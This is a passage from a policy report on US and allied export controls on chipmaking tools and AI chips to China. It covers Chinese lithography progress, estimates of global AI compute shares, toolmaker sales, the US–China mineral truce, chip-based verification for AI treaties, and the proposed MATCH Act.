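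Trends in research spending fit the backfire argument less well. CSIS found that spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. One explanation is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 alarmed China without cutting off foreign help, while those of 2022 and 2023 did cut it off. Another is that stockpiling of foreign tools temporarily took sales from Chinese companies. The data also omit SMEE and Huawei's equipment ventures, which don't publish such accounts and may have reacted most strongly.

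A government mandate explains part of the recent rise. Since the end of 2025, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese companies. Beijing might eventually have imposed such a rule without American controls, but the controls made it much easier to justify.

### How far Chinese lithography has got

A reported Chinese lithography "breakthrough" can be a working light source, a machine that prints wafers, or one that a fab can rely on all day. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects forecasts from volunteers, set its minimum for high-volume manufacturing at 140 wafers an hour for immersion machines and 90 for EUV. No Chinese machine is known to have reached either rate.

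| | Light source | Working machine | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | Chinese lasers exist, but some prototypes use foreign ones | On trial at SMIC and Huawei | Not yet; a few machines built for testing |
| EUV | Works, but far too weak | Prototype makes light, no chips | None |

### The immersion scanner

SMEE is the oldest of the three companies involved. Yuliangsheng, founded in Shanghai in 2022, came out of SiCarrier. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that press reports and AI Futures Project link SiCarrier to Huawei, which denies any affiliation. The state-owned Shanghai Aishengna, set up in 2023, has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng.

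SMEE's record is a reason for caution. It built a prototype of its 90-nanometre dry scanner in 2011 but never sold many. In December 2023 a shareholder posted that SMEE had developed a 28-nanometre machine, then deleted the post. In April 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) relayed a Korean report that SMEE was advertising a scanner for 10-nanometre chips as already in mass production, without giving specifications. At a trade fair that year, SMEE reportedly claimed only that a customer was in the last stage of validating its 28-nanometre immersion machine.

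The evidence for Yuliangsheng's machine is better, because SMIC, a leading fab, is testing it. The trials began in 2025, according to *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025). The machine is meant for 28-nanometre chips and could in theory reach 7 nanometres with multi-patterning. The Financial Times compared it to an ASML model from 2008.

*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) identified Aishengna as the manufacturer of immersion machines, with plans for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin's source called this mass production but said the machine needed further testing. Potkin reported that deliveries were due later in the year, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had already shipped. By September the Financial Times had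 reported a target of 12 Yuliangsheng machines by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The companies are closely connected, so the two targets may overlap. SMIC and Huawei were still trying the machine on simpler chips.

These numbers are small beside the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML ships in a year. But China may be making only about 20,000 advanced wafers a month, which would take 11 to 20 scanners as fast as ASML's NXT:1980Di, or 22 to 39 at RAND's minimum speed. The scanners Aishengna plans to make in 2026 and 2027 would therefore be enough for a good part of China's current advanced production, if they were precise enough.

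That is the biggest doubt, because nobody has published the machine's overlay or speed. JP Morgan analysts quoted by Potkin pointed out that making a handful of machines is very different from making machines that work reliably over thousands of wafer runs.

Chinese toolmakers also struggle to get parts. The Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The newspaper's sources suggested the lenses came from the second-hand market. A company could build prototypes with salvaged lenses, but it could hardly make 20 machines a year that way. Huawei's investment arm has put money into a Chinese lens maker and into RSLaser, which makes lasers for scanners. Some critical components still come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers have held back output.

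A scanner also needs other products to print chips. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* puts Tokyo Electron's share of the market for machines that apply and develop photoresist at about 90%. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the resist for immersion lithography. Japan could restrict either product, so even a fully Chinese scanner would not make SMIC independent.

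### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) revealed a Chinese EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team of former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025. It fills almost a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. It generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by the time of the report, mainly because China has struggled to match Zeiss's optics.

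The project supports parts of both arguments. China began aggressively recruiting foreign-based chip experts in 2019, the year the Dutch government stopped ASML's EUV sale, and the effort now involves thousands of engineers. But the team relies on people who learned the technology at ASML and on components from older ASML machines, bought partly through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography equipment under cameras. ASML's future competitors can therefore learn from every ASML machine that reaches China, a point ASML's argument tends to leave out. Three people who knew the project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years.

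Other Chinese groups are working on the light source alone. In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt source that it says contains 90% Chinese parts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a machine with one fortieth of that power could print chips for research but would be too slow for production.

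Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that China announces such prototypes partly to persuade Western governments that the controls are pointless. Another Korean professor adds that state-funded projects need results to show. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes both. Neither motive could explain the Shenzhen machine, because China kept it secret.

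### When might the machines be ready?

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, the Swiss bank (September 2026) | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |
| AI Futures Project (June 2026) | 2032–2038, in large-scale use for 7 nm chips | 2037–2044, in large-scale use for 5 nm chips |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis (March 2026) | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
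| Reuters' sources (December 2025) | – | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 (official goal) or 2030 (more realistic) |

The AI Futures Project forecast assumes that China will take about as long as ASML did. For immersion, it compares Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to produce the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began commercial 7-nanometre production three years after that. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036 for China. A separate calculation, based on when the industry and SMEE began work on DUV, widens the range to 2032 to 2038. For EUV, the same method starts from ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, or from the American consortium of 1997.

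The UBS forecast for immersion looks much more optimistic, but it may be for an easier goal. UBS thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004, when ASML shipped its first immersion machine. ASML was shipping an immersion machine for volume production by 2007, but took until 2015 to reach the NXT:1980Di. China could therefore be making immersion scanners in quantity by 2030 and still depend on ASML's machines to make its best chips.

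ASML is only one example, and China can copy a solution that ASML took two decades to find. It already knows that molten tin works better than the xenon ASML tried first. China also has more state money, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to help with software and simulation, though it doesn't estimate by how much. But China's suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf had. The mid-2030s seem a little late for a Chinese 7-nanometre immersion scanner, now that a state company is building machines for three chipmakers. There is no comparable reason to expect commercial EUV before the late 2030s.

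### How would China have done without the controls?

Naura's growth and SMEE's delays can't settle whether the controls slow China's toolmakers or spur them on, because both need comparing with what would have happened without the controls. Comparing types of tool doesn't solve the problem. China is weakest in lithography, the most tightly controlled type, but it would probably lag there anyway, because lithography is so hard to replicate. That difficulty is partly why the United States and its allies chose to control it.

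*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in fields affected by the American restrictions with those in unaffected fields, before and after the restrictions began. American applications to the Chinese patent office fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields, relative to unaffected ones. Applications from Chinese inventors and from other countries did not fall significantly. Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because they expected to sell less in the United States. These results suggest that less American technology reached China through patents, but they cover many fields besides chipmaking tools, and a patent count doesn't measure whether a machine works.

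Other studies address the question less directly. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matches scientific phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents to the countries whose research papers contain them. This measures China's dependence on American science over time, but not how much of any change the controls caused. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) tracks how often developers copied AI software projects in the weeks around four American policy announcements. That is long enough for developers to react but too short for toolmakers, which need years.

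A better study would follow individual fabs and toolmakers from well before 2018. It would record which foreign tools and parts each could still buy, and measure progress by working machines and good wafers rather than by revenue. It would also have to account for fabs that prepare for restrictions before they are imposed. YMTC was replacing American tools three years before the United States restricted it, so fabs that aren't under restrictions are an imperfect comparison for those that are. Chinese fabs keep most of the necessary data secret.

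The answer also depends on which controls are meant. ASML's prediction is about a move from partial restrictions on immersion scanners to a nearly complete ban. Chinese fabs already have to buy half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers, and the government already wants a Chinese scanner, so a ban would add less motivation than the shock of 2018 did. It would still change how fabs behave, because SMIC has little reason to risk good wafers on Yuliangsheng's machine while it can use ASML's.

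A ban could speed up Chinese toolmakers and still leave China with fewer machines for years. Suppose that without a ban, Chinese fabs would import 60 immersion scanners a year from the start of 2027, and that a ban would bring forward a good Chinese scanner from 2035 to 2032. By the start of 2032, the fabs would have gone without 300 machines. If Aishengna built 20 a year, it would need 15 years to replace them.

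## How have the controls changed the world's supply of AI computing power?

About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The controls explain part of that gap, and much larger American investment in AI explains a good deal of the rest. China's spending on foreign chipmaking equipment rose for two years after the first controls, because its fabs bought what they still could. China has also restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers need. The United States and China have suspended some of their newest measures against each other until January 2027.

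### Counting the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives its most recent count, from October 2026, which adds each country's imports of AI chips since 2022 to the chips it made itself. By this count, 72% of the computing power ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and roughly 18% in all other countries. Customs records don't track smuggled chips reliably, though. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

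Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner, including the big American cloud companies and Chinese customers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses these data to estimate China's share at about 11%, measured in gigawatts of electric power. This probably overstates China's share of computing power, because a Huawei chip does less work than a new Nvidia chip with the same electricity.

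An older method is to look for individual computing clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assembled a dataset of 500. In May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of their performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. But the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's total, according to *US vs China*, a website that presents it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the dataset's figures for China as lower bounds because China publishes so little about its computing infrastructure.

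| Method | United States | China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records and domestic production, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Smugglers mislabel or hide chips |
| Chips by owner, in gigawatts | – | about 11% | Less efficient chips count for more |
| Known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Covers a small part of the total |

The results are similar, but all three datasets come from Epoch AI, so they are not independent. The world total allows a rough check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had received 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of its total. China's total would then be about 2 million, or 12% of the world's.

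The smuggling estimate is the least certain part of that sum, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. More recent data from SemiAnalysis suggest the upper half of that range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If a server needs about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that is roughly a million H100s.

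These counts don't show who uses the chips. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia or Indonesia, and people outside China can run Chinese models on American hardware. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure helps those models spread. Chinese developers publish the models for anyone to download, so the models can gain customers abroad without using any of China's own chips.

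### How much of the gap comes from the controls?

The United States would probably lead by a wide margin even without controls. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford's index, as reported on the *US vs China* site. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out most Chinese state funding and what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own revenue. But Chinese developers also have less income to spend on chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

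*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead of the G7 countries and their partners in energy, so a lack of electricity doesn't explain China's small share of the world's AI computing power. Plentiful power also reduces the effect of the controls, because a Chinese data centre can run more of Huawei's less efficient chips.

Nvidia's earlier sales suggest how large the effect of the controls might be. In 2023 the company told investors that China and the other destinations covered by that October's rules had been contributing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had received 20% of the world's new computing power since 2022 instead of 10%, and every other country's share had shrunk in proportion, the United States would have about three times as much as China instead of seven times. This probably overstates the effect, because American spending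 on data centres rose sharply after 2023 and would have reduced China's share anyway.

The Chinese government is now also limiting China's supply of computing power. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent by the American measure of performance, so the chips in Hong Kong could add almost a third to the 2 million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025.

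The controls have probably changed where AI computing power goes more than how much of it exists. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Demand has exceeded what TSMC and the memory makers can supply for most of that time, so when Nvidia couldn't sell a chip in China, it could usually sell one elsewhere.

The best evidence about the future comes from *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, an American research firm that studies China's economy. The paper compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power Chinese companies can use, including rented chips. In one scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the other, the US government stops H200 sales and strictly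 enforces its rules on smuggling and rentals.

| Size of the American lead | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027, strict enforcement would double the lead from 6 times to 12 times, so a large part of China's computing power still depends on American decisions. By 2030, China's own production matters more. Even under strict enforcement, fast growth in that production would cut the lead from 17 times to 5 times, which the controls on chipmaking tools are meant to prevent. These scenarios rest on assumptions about Chinese fabs, whose current output is hard to estimate.

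### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In late 2025 Tencent said it would spend less on equipment that year than it had planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading American models because it was trained with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research.

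Chinese companies have some incentive to blame American rules for their own shortcomings, but Tencent's statement is harder to dismiss because the company had the cash and was explaining to shareholders why it hadn't spent it. The shortage may also get worse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Chinese demand is growing faster than domestic supply can grow, even on generous assumptions about Huawei.

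Developers have responded by making models that need less computation, such as DeepSeek's, which activate only a small part of their parameters for each word. Companies also divide their work among different chips. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, they already use Chinese-made chips to run popular models for users and have begun to train new models on them. Training is harder to move to these chips because thousands of them must work together without errors. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will still prefer Western chips for training for several years.

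Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, nonetheless says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is technically plausible, alongside leaked remarks by Liang on Huawei's systems. If the claim is true, Chinese companies can train large models without Nvidia, though probably at a higher cost.

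The United States has a sevenfold lead over China in computing power, but its lead in models is much smaller. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where users compare answers, and Goujon and colleagues rate the two sides as equal in models. But votes on single answers are a poor measure of how many experiments a company can run or how many AI agents it can keep working at once, which depend more directly on chips.

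### What toolmakers sold to China

ASML's sales to China quadrupled in the two years after October 2022. The amounts below come from the shares and totals in its annual results. ASML gave its 2026 forecast as a share of all sales, including servicing.

| Year | Machines sold to China | Share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about €2.2 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | about €6.4 billion | 29% |
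| 2024 | about €8.9 billion | 41% |
| 2025 | about €8.1 billion | 33% |
| 2026, forecast | about €8 billion with servicing, if total sales reach €40 billion | about 20% of all sales |

China's quarterly share of ASML's machine sales rose before each deadline. It went from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when ASML was using its last licences for the newest immersion scanners. It reached 49% in the first half of 2024, before the Dutch government listed the older scanners that September, and fell to 27% in the last quarter of that year. Fear of the rules was one cause, but ASML said it was also working through old Chinese orders, which it could finally fill because chipmakers elsewhere had postponed deliveries.

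The forecast fall in China's share of ASML's revenue in 2026 mostly reflects growth in other countries. ASML's Chinese sales in 2024, including servicing, were €10.2 billion, or 36% of its revenue. If they dropped to €8 billion, that would be a fall of about a fifth, but China's share would almost halve because TSMC, Samsung and others are buying so many EUV machines. Zhang reported that Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, expects new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

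American and Japanese toolmakers' sales to China also surged. The House Select Committee calculated that the five largest toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and that China accounted for 39% of their sales. Lam Research had warned in October 2022 that the new rules would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023, yet China provided 42% of its revenue in the financial year that ended in June 2024. Chinese fabs bought equipment for older chips instead of the advanced tools that Lam could no longer sell them.

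That dependence has since declined. China's share of revenue fell between the 2024 and 2025 financial years from 37% to 30% at Applied Materials, from 42% to 34% at Lam and from 43% to 33% at KLA. It stayed above 40% at Tokyo Electron. In one respect, these companies have more to lose from a new rule than ASML, because they have no product that customers elsewhere must buy from them, as ASML has with its EUV machine.

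### Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants

Two South Korean companies make a large share of the world's memory chips in China. Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory, which stores data in phones and servers, at a plant in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi and has a flash memory plant in Dalian. All three plants use American equipment, so the October 2022 rules could have stopped them from getting new machines and parts.

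The US government gave both companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it made the exemption indefinite by naming their plants "validated end users", which can receive listed equipment without individual licences. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year, and that it would license what the plants needed to keep operating but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. Just before the deadline, it reportedly granted annual approvals for 2026.

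The plants can therefore keep working, but their owners have to ask for permission again every year. The owners have also been unable to install EUV machines there. SK Hynix reportedly planned to get around this by flying half-finished wafers from Wuxi to South Korea for the EUV steps and then back to China.

The plants affect AI mainly through the general supply of memory. The two companies make their high-bandwidth memory in South Korea, but servers also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM and flash. Closing the plants would cause shortages for American data centres as well as Chinese phone makers, so Washington has a strong reason to keep renewing the approvals. Limiting the plants to older technology reduces the world's dependence on chips made in China more slowly than closing them would.

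### China's minerals and the truce

China's main leverage is in raw materials, where Goujon and colleagues rate it as dominant. It refines nearly all of the world's gallium, used in radio and power chips, and most of its germanium, used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. Rare earths go into the magnets that move a scanner's wafer stage. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies just over 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, but has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. The 5% figure is a poor measure of risk because a factory that lacks one essential material may have to stop.

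Beijing has often timed its restrictions to follow American or allied ones. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its first order restricting scanner exports, it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. It banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024, one day after BIS released a large set of controls on chipmaking tools. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, it required licences to export seven rare earths, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of magnets made with them. Traders found ways around the bans, as they had with chips. Reuters reported in 2025 that Chinese antimony, another banned metal, was reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

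The most serious confrontation followed the affiliates rule, which the United States announced in September 2025 and which covered companies owned by listed ones. Applied Materials expected the rule to reduce its revenue by about $600 million in its next financial year. The rule would have applied to Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars. The day after BIS announced the rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and car plants as far away as Brazil and Japan faced shortages. On 9 October China announced its much wider rare-earth rules.

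At the end of that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended its October rules and its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States.

Both governments extended the one-year truce by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect on 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, so the affiliates rule stayed suspended. China extended its waivers for rare earths the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) linked the timing to an expected meeting between the two presidents.

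| Suspended measure | Government | Suspension runs until |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth rules of October 2025 | China | January 2027 |
| Ban on sales of dual-use goods to 16 American organisations | China | January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |

The third measure dates from April 2025, and exporters must still apply for a licence to supply the 16 organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The fourth also left some restrictions in place, including China's ban on exporting dual-use goods to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

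The truce has so far survived a sharp tightening of American chip controls. BIS issued its rule on rented chips on 19 November and four days later put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List. The next day, China announced that it was extending its suspension of some export controls on gallium and germanium, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. But Beijing may have wanted to wait until January, when it can let several suspensions lapse at once.

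China has also prepared to retaliate. Under decrees it issued in 2026, a foreign company that breaks a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions can face severe punishment, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A toolmaker that stopped servicing a Chinese fab on American orders could then be punished in China, where it has staff and property.

### Chip supply as a basis for AI agreements

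Some researchers who want governments to limit dangerous AI see the same chokepoints as a way to verify an agreement. Ansari (2026) summarises the reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: large data centres use so much power that they are hard to hide, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and inspectors can measure computing power.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear industry. Only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while each type of controlled dual-use nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 makers. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries with approved safety rules for advanced AI could import the best chips, which would give other countries a reason to adopt such rules.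 Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and inspectors would make random checks that owners still had their chips.

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until scientists know how to do so safely. Governments would first locate existing chips, then track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, which is fewer than developers used to train DeepSeek-R1. No one could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. Countries that did not join would face export controls on chips and the means of making them.

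The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about a millionth of the world's present stock. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggling to China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 80,000 groups of 16. To enforce the limit, governments would have to count chips far more accurately than they do now. They could use factory records to count new chips, since TSMC knows how many it has made, but not to count chips that smugglers have already scattered.

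There may be little time to build a system for verifying a treaty. Ansari reviewed 20 technical mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as meters inside the chips, are the least developed. They would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, China may have more chip factories that depend less on foreign tools, so inspectors would have fewer foreign suppliers' records to check its output against.

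CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy to push China back as far as possible while the United States races to human-level AI. If China sees them this way, it has good reason to replace the suppliers on which an AI agreement would rely. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* adds that China's retaliation has turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage. The controls also affect trust in the technology itself. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking devices for AI chips, much like those a treaty inspector would need, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor".

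Supporters of strict controls reply that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. Rhodium Group attributes this view to Anthropic and others who want tighter rules. Controls also give the United States something to offer, since China has more reason to accept inspections if it gets chips in return. The truce shows that the two governments can bargain over restrictions in this way. But the truce has lasted because either side can restore its restrictions within weeks, while a country could not take back what inspectors had learned in its data centres.

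## What would the MATCH Act change?

The MATCH Act would write American restrictions on chipmaking tools into law and give the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to adopt the same ones. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to Dutch and Japanese machines. The original bills of April 2026 would end sales of immersion scanners to Chinese-owned fabs and stop ASML from servicing the scanners those fabs already have. Congress had not passed the act by 9 December 2026, but a softer version was in the annual defence bill, which the House could vote on within days.

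### Two bans in one bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the House bill on 2 April. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a similar bill in the Senate on 13 April. Its cosponsors include Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gives officials 60 days to list the tools and components that China and a few other hostile countries can't make in high volume at a comparable quality. These are known as chokepoint tools. The bill puts some of them on the list from the start:

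- everything that already needs a licence for any destination in China
- every immersion scanner, whatever its overlay
- tools that etch and fill the vertical connections through stacked chips, as in high-bandwidth memory
- cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes for flash memory at very low temperatures
- tools that deposit cobalt, which some chipmakers use in their finest wiring.

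Dutch and American rules now depend on whether a scanner's overlay is below 1.50 or 2.40 nanometres. The bill would make those limits irrelevant for sales to China. It would cover the NXT:1965i, which needs no Dutch licence today, and even the XT:1900i of 2007.

The bill calls for a country-wide ban on chokepoint tools. Exporters would need a licence to send one anywhere in China or service one there, and officials would follow a "policy of denial", which leaves less room for approval than a presumption of denial. Existing foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt.

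A separate ban would apply to sales to Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips, and to every facility of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese toolmakers. It would extend far beyond chokepoint tools, to any foreign product that contains some controlled American content or a chip presumably made with the help of American technology. Read literally, this would include an air conditioner sold to SMIC by a Japanese company.

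The customer ban also covers companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with a named company, and the bill doesn't limit this to facilities in China. The ban could in theory cover the fab of a European chipmaker that develops a product with Hua Hong. Officials probably wouldn't apply it that way, but the wording gives critics good reason to call the bill too broad.

BIS now has to assess each subsidiary of a listed company separately. The bill would automatically cover any subsidiary or joint venture that SMIC set up next year, Tom's Hardware points out. That would restore much of the suspended affiliates rule for chipmakers, and the president could not suspend it again in a trade truce. Lawmakers also want to stop these companies from buying tools for older fabs and later moving them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access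 to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. Hua Hong's move into 7-nanometre chips shows why this worries them.

### How long allies would have

Once the House bill became law, American diplomats would have 150 days to persuade every country that makes chokepoint tools to adopt both bans. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. They would also have to tell Congress what they had done to keep China from stockpiling in the meantime. Stockpiling is a reasonable worry because ASML's sales to China rose before earlier deadlines.

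If a country had not matched the bans by then, US officials would have to extend US export controls to its chipmaking tools. They could do this by widening the foreign direct product rule and ending its exemption for the Netherlands and Japan, or by restricting what ASML and Tokyo Electron may do with American components. The United States could lift these controls once the country adopted its own.

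The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) puts more weight on diplomacy and mentions "positive incentives" for allies. Before extending controls to an ally, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially undermine national security. This could let a reluctant administration avoid extending the controls, because the bill has no provision for cases where an ally refuses but officials see no such harm in waiting.

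The Senate bill also defines when a Chinese alternative is good enough to keep a tool off the list. The alternative's makers would have to be able to meet 75% of demand from the hostile countries, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would have to be as willing to use it as the market leader's product. Under both bills, only alternatives that qualify on the day the act becomes law count, so later Chinese progress would not by itself take a tool off the list.

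The House and Senate bills have the same main aims, but the certification in the Senate bill could matter a good deal in a dispute with an ally. The House bill also expires after five years, and the Senate bill doesn't. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, nonetheless calls the two bills identical in substance.

Baumgartner softened the House bill before the committee vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days, which the original bill would have allowed only with an extension. If the act became law on 31 December 2026, the basic deadline would be 28 August 2027 instead of 30 May, and an extension could move it to 27 October. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved the bill on 22 April by 36 votes to 8.

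| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list of tools and fabs | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One extension of up to | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Sales to restricted fabs | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, standard unclear |
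| Before the US acts alone | Ally has not matched | Ally has not matched, diplomacy has failed and delay would harm security | Ally has not matched |
| Expires | After 5 years | No expiry | After 5 years |

The committee's text is unclear about what standard would apply to licence applications for servicing. The clause that requires a licence doesn't set one, but a later clause has officials certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which may mean the presumption of denial that applies to sales.

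The committee version also suggests using General Prohibition 10, an existing American rule that forbids companies to service illegally exported goods. That would be a weak basis for a general ban because most of ASML's scanners in China arrived legally. Officials would need to show that an owner had since broken the rules, for example by moving a machine to another fab without permission.

### What the defence bill keeps

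The MATCH Act has depended on the defence bill since the summer. By July senators had included the act in their debate on that bill, together with two bills on AI chips, according to an article posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). The tech industry opposed all three. The House passed its version of the defence bill that month by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason.

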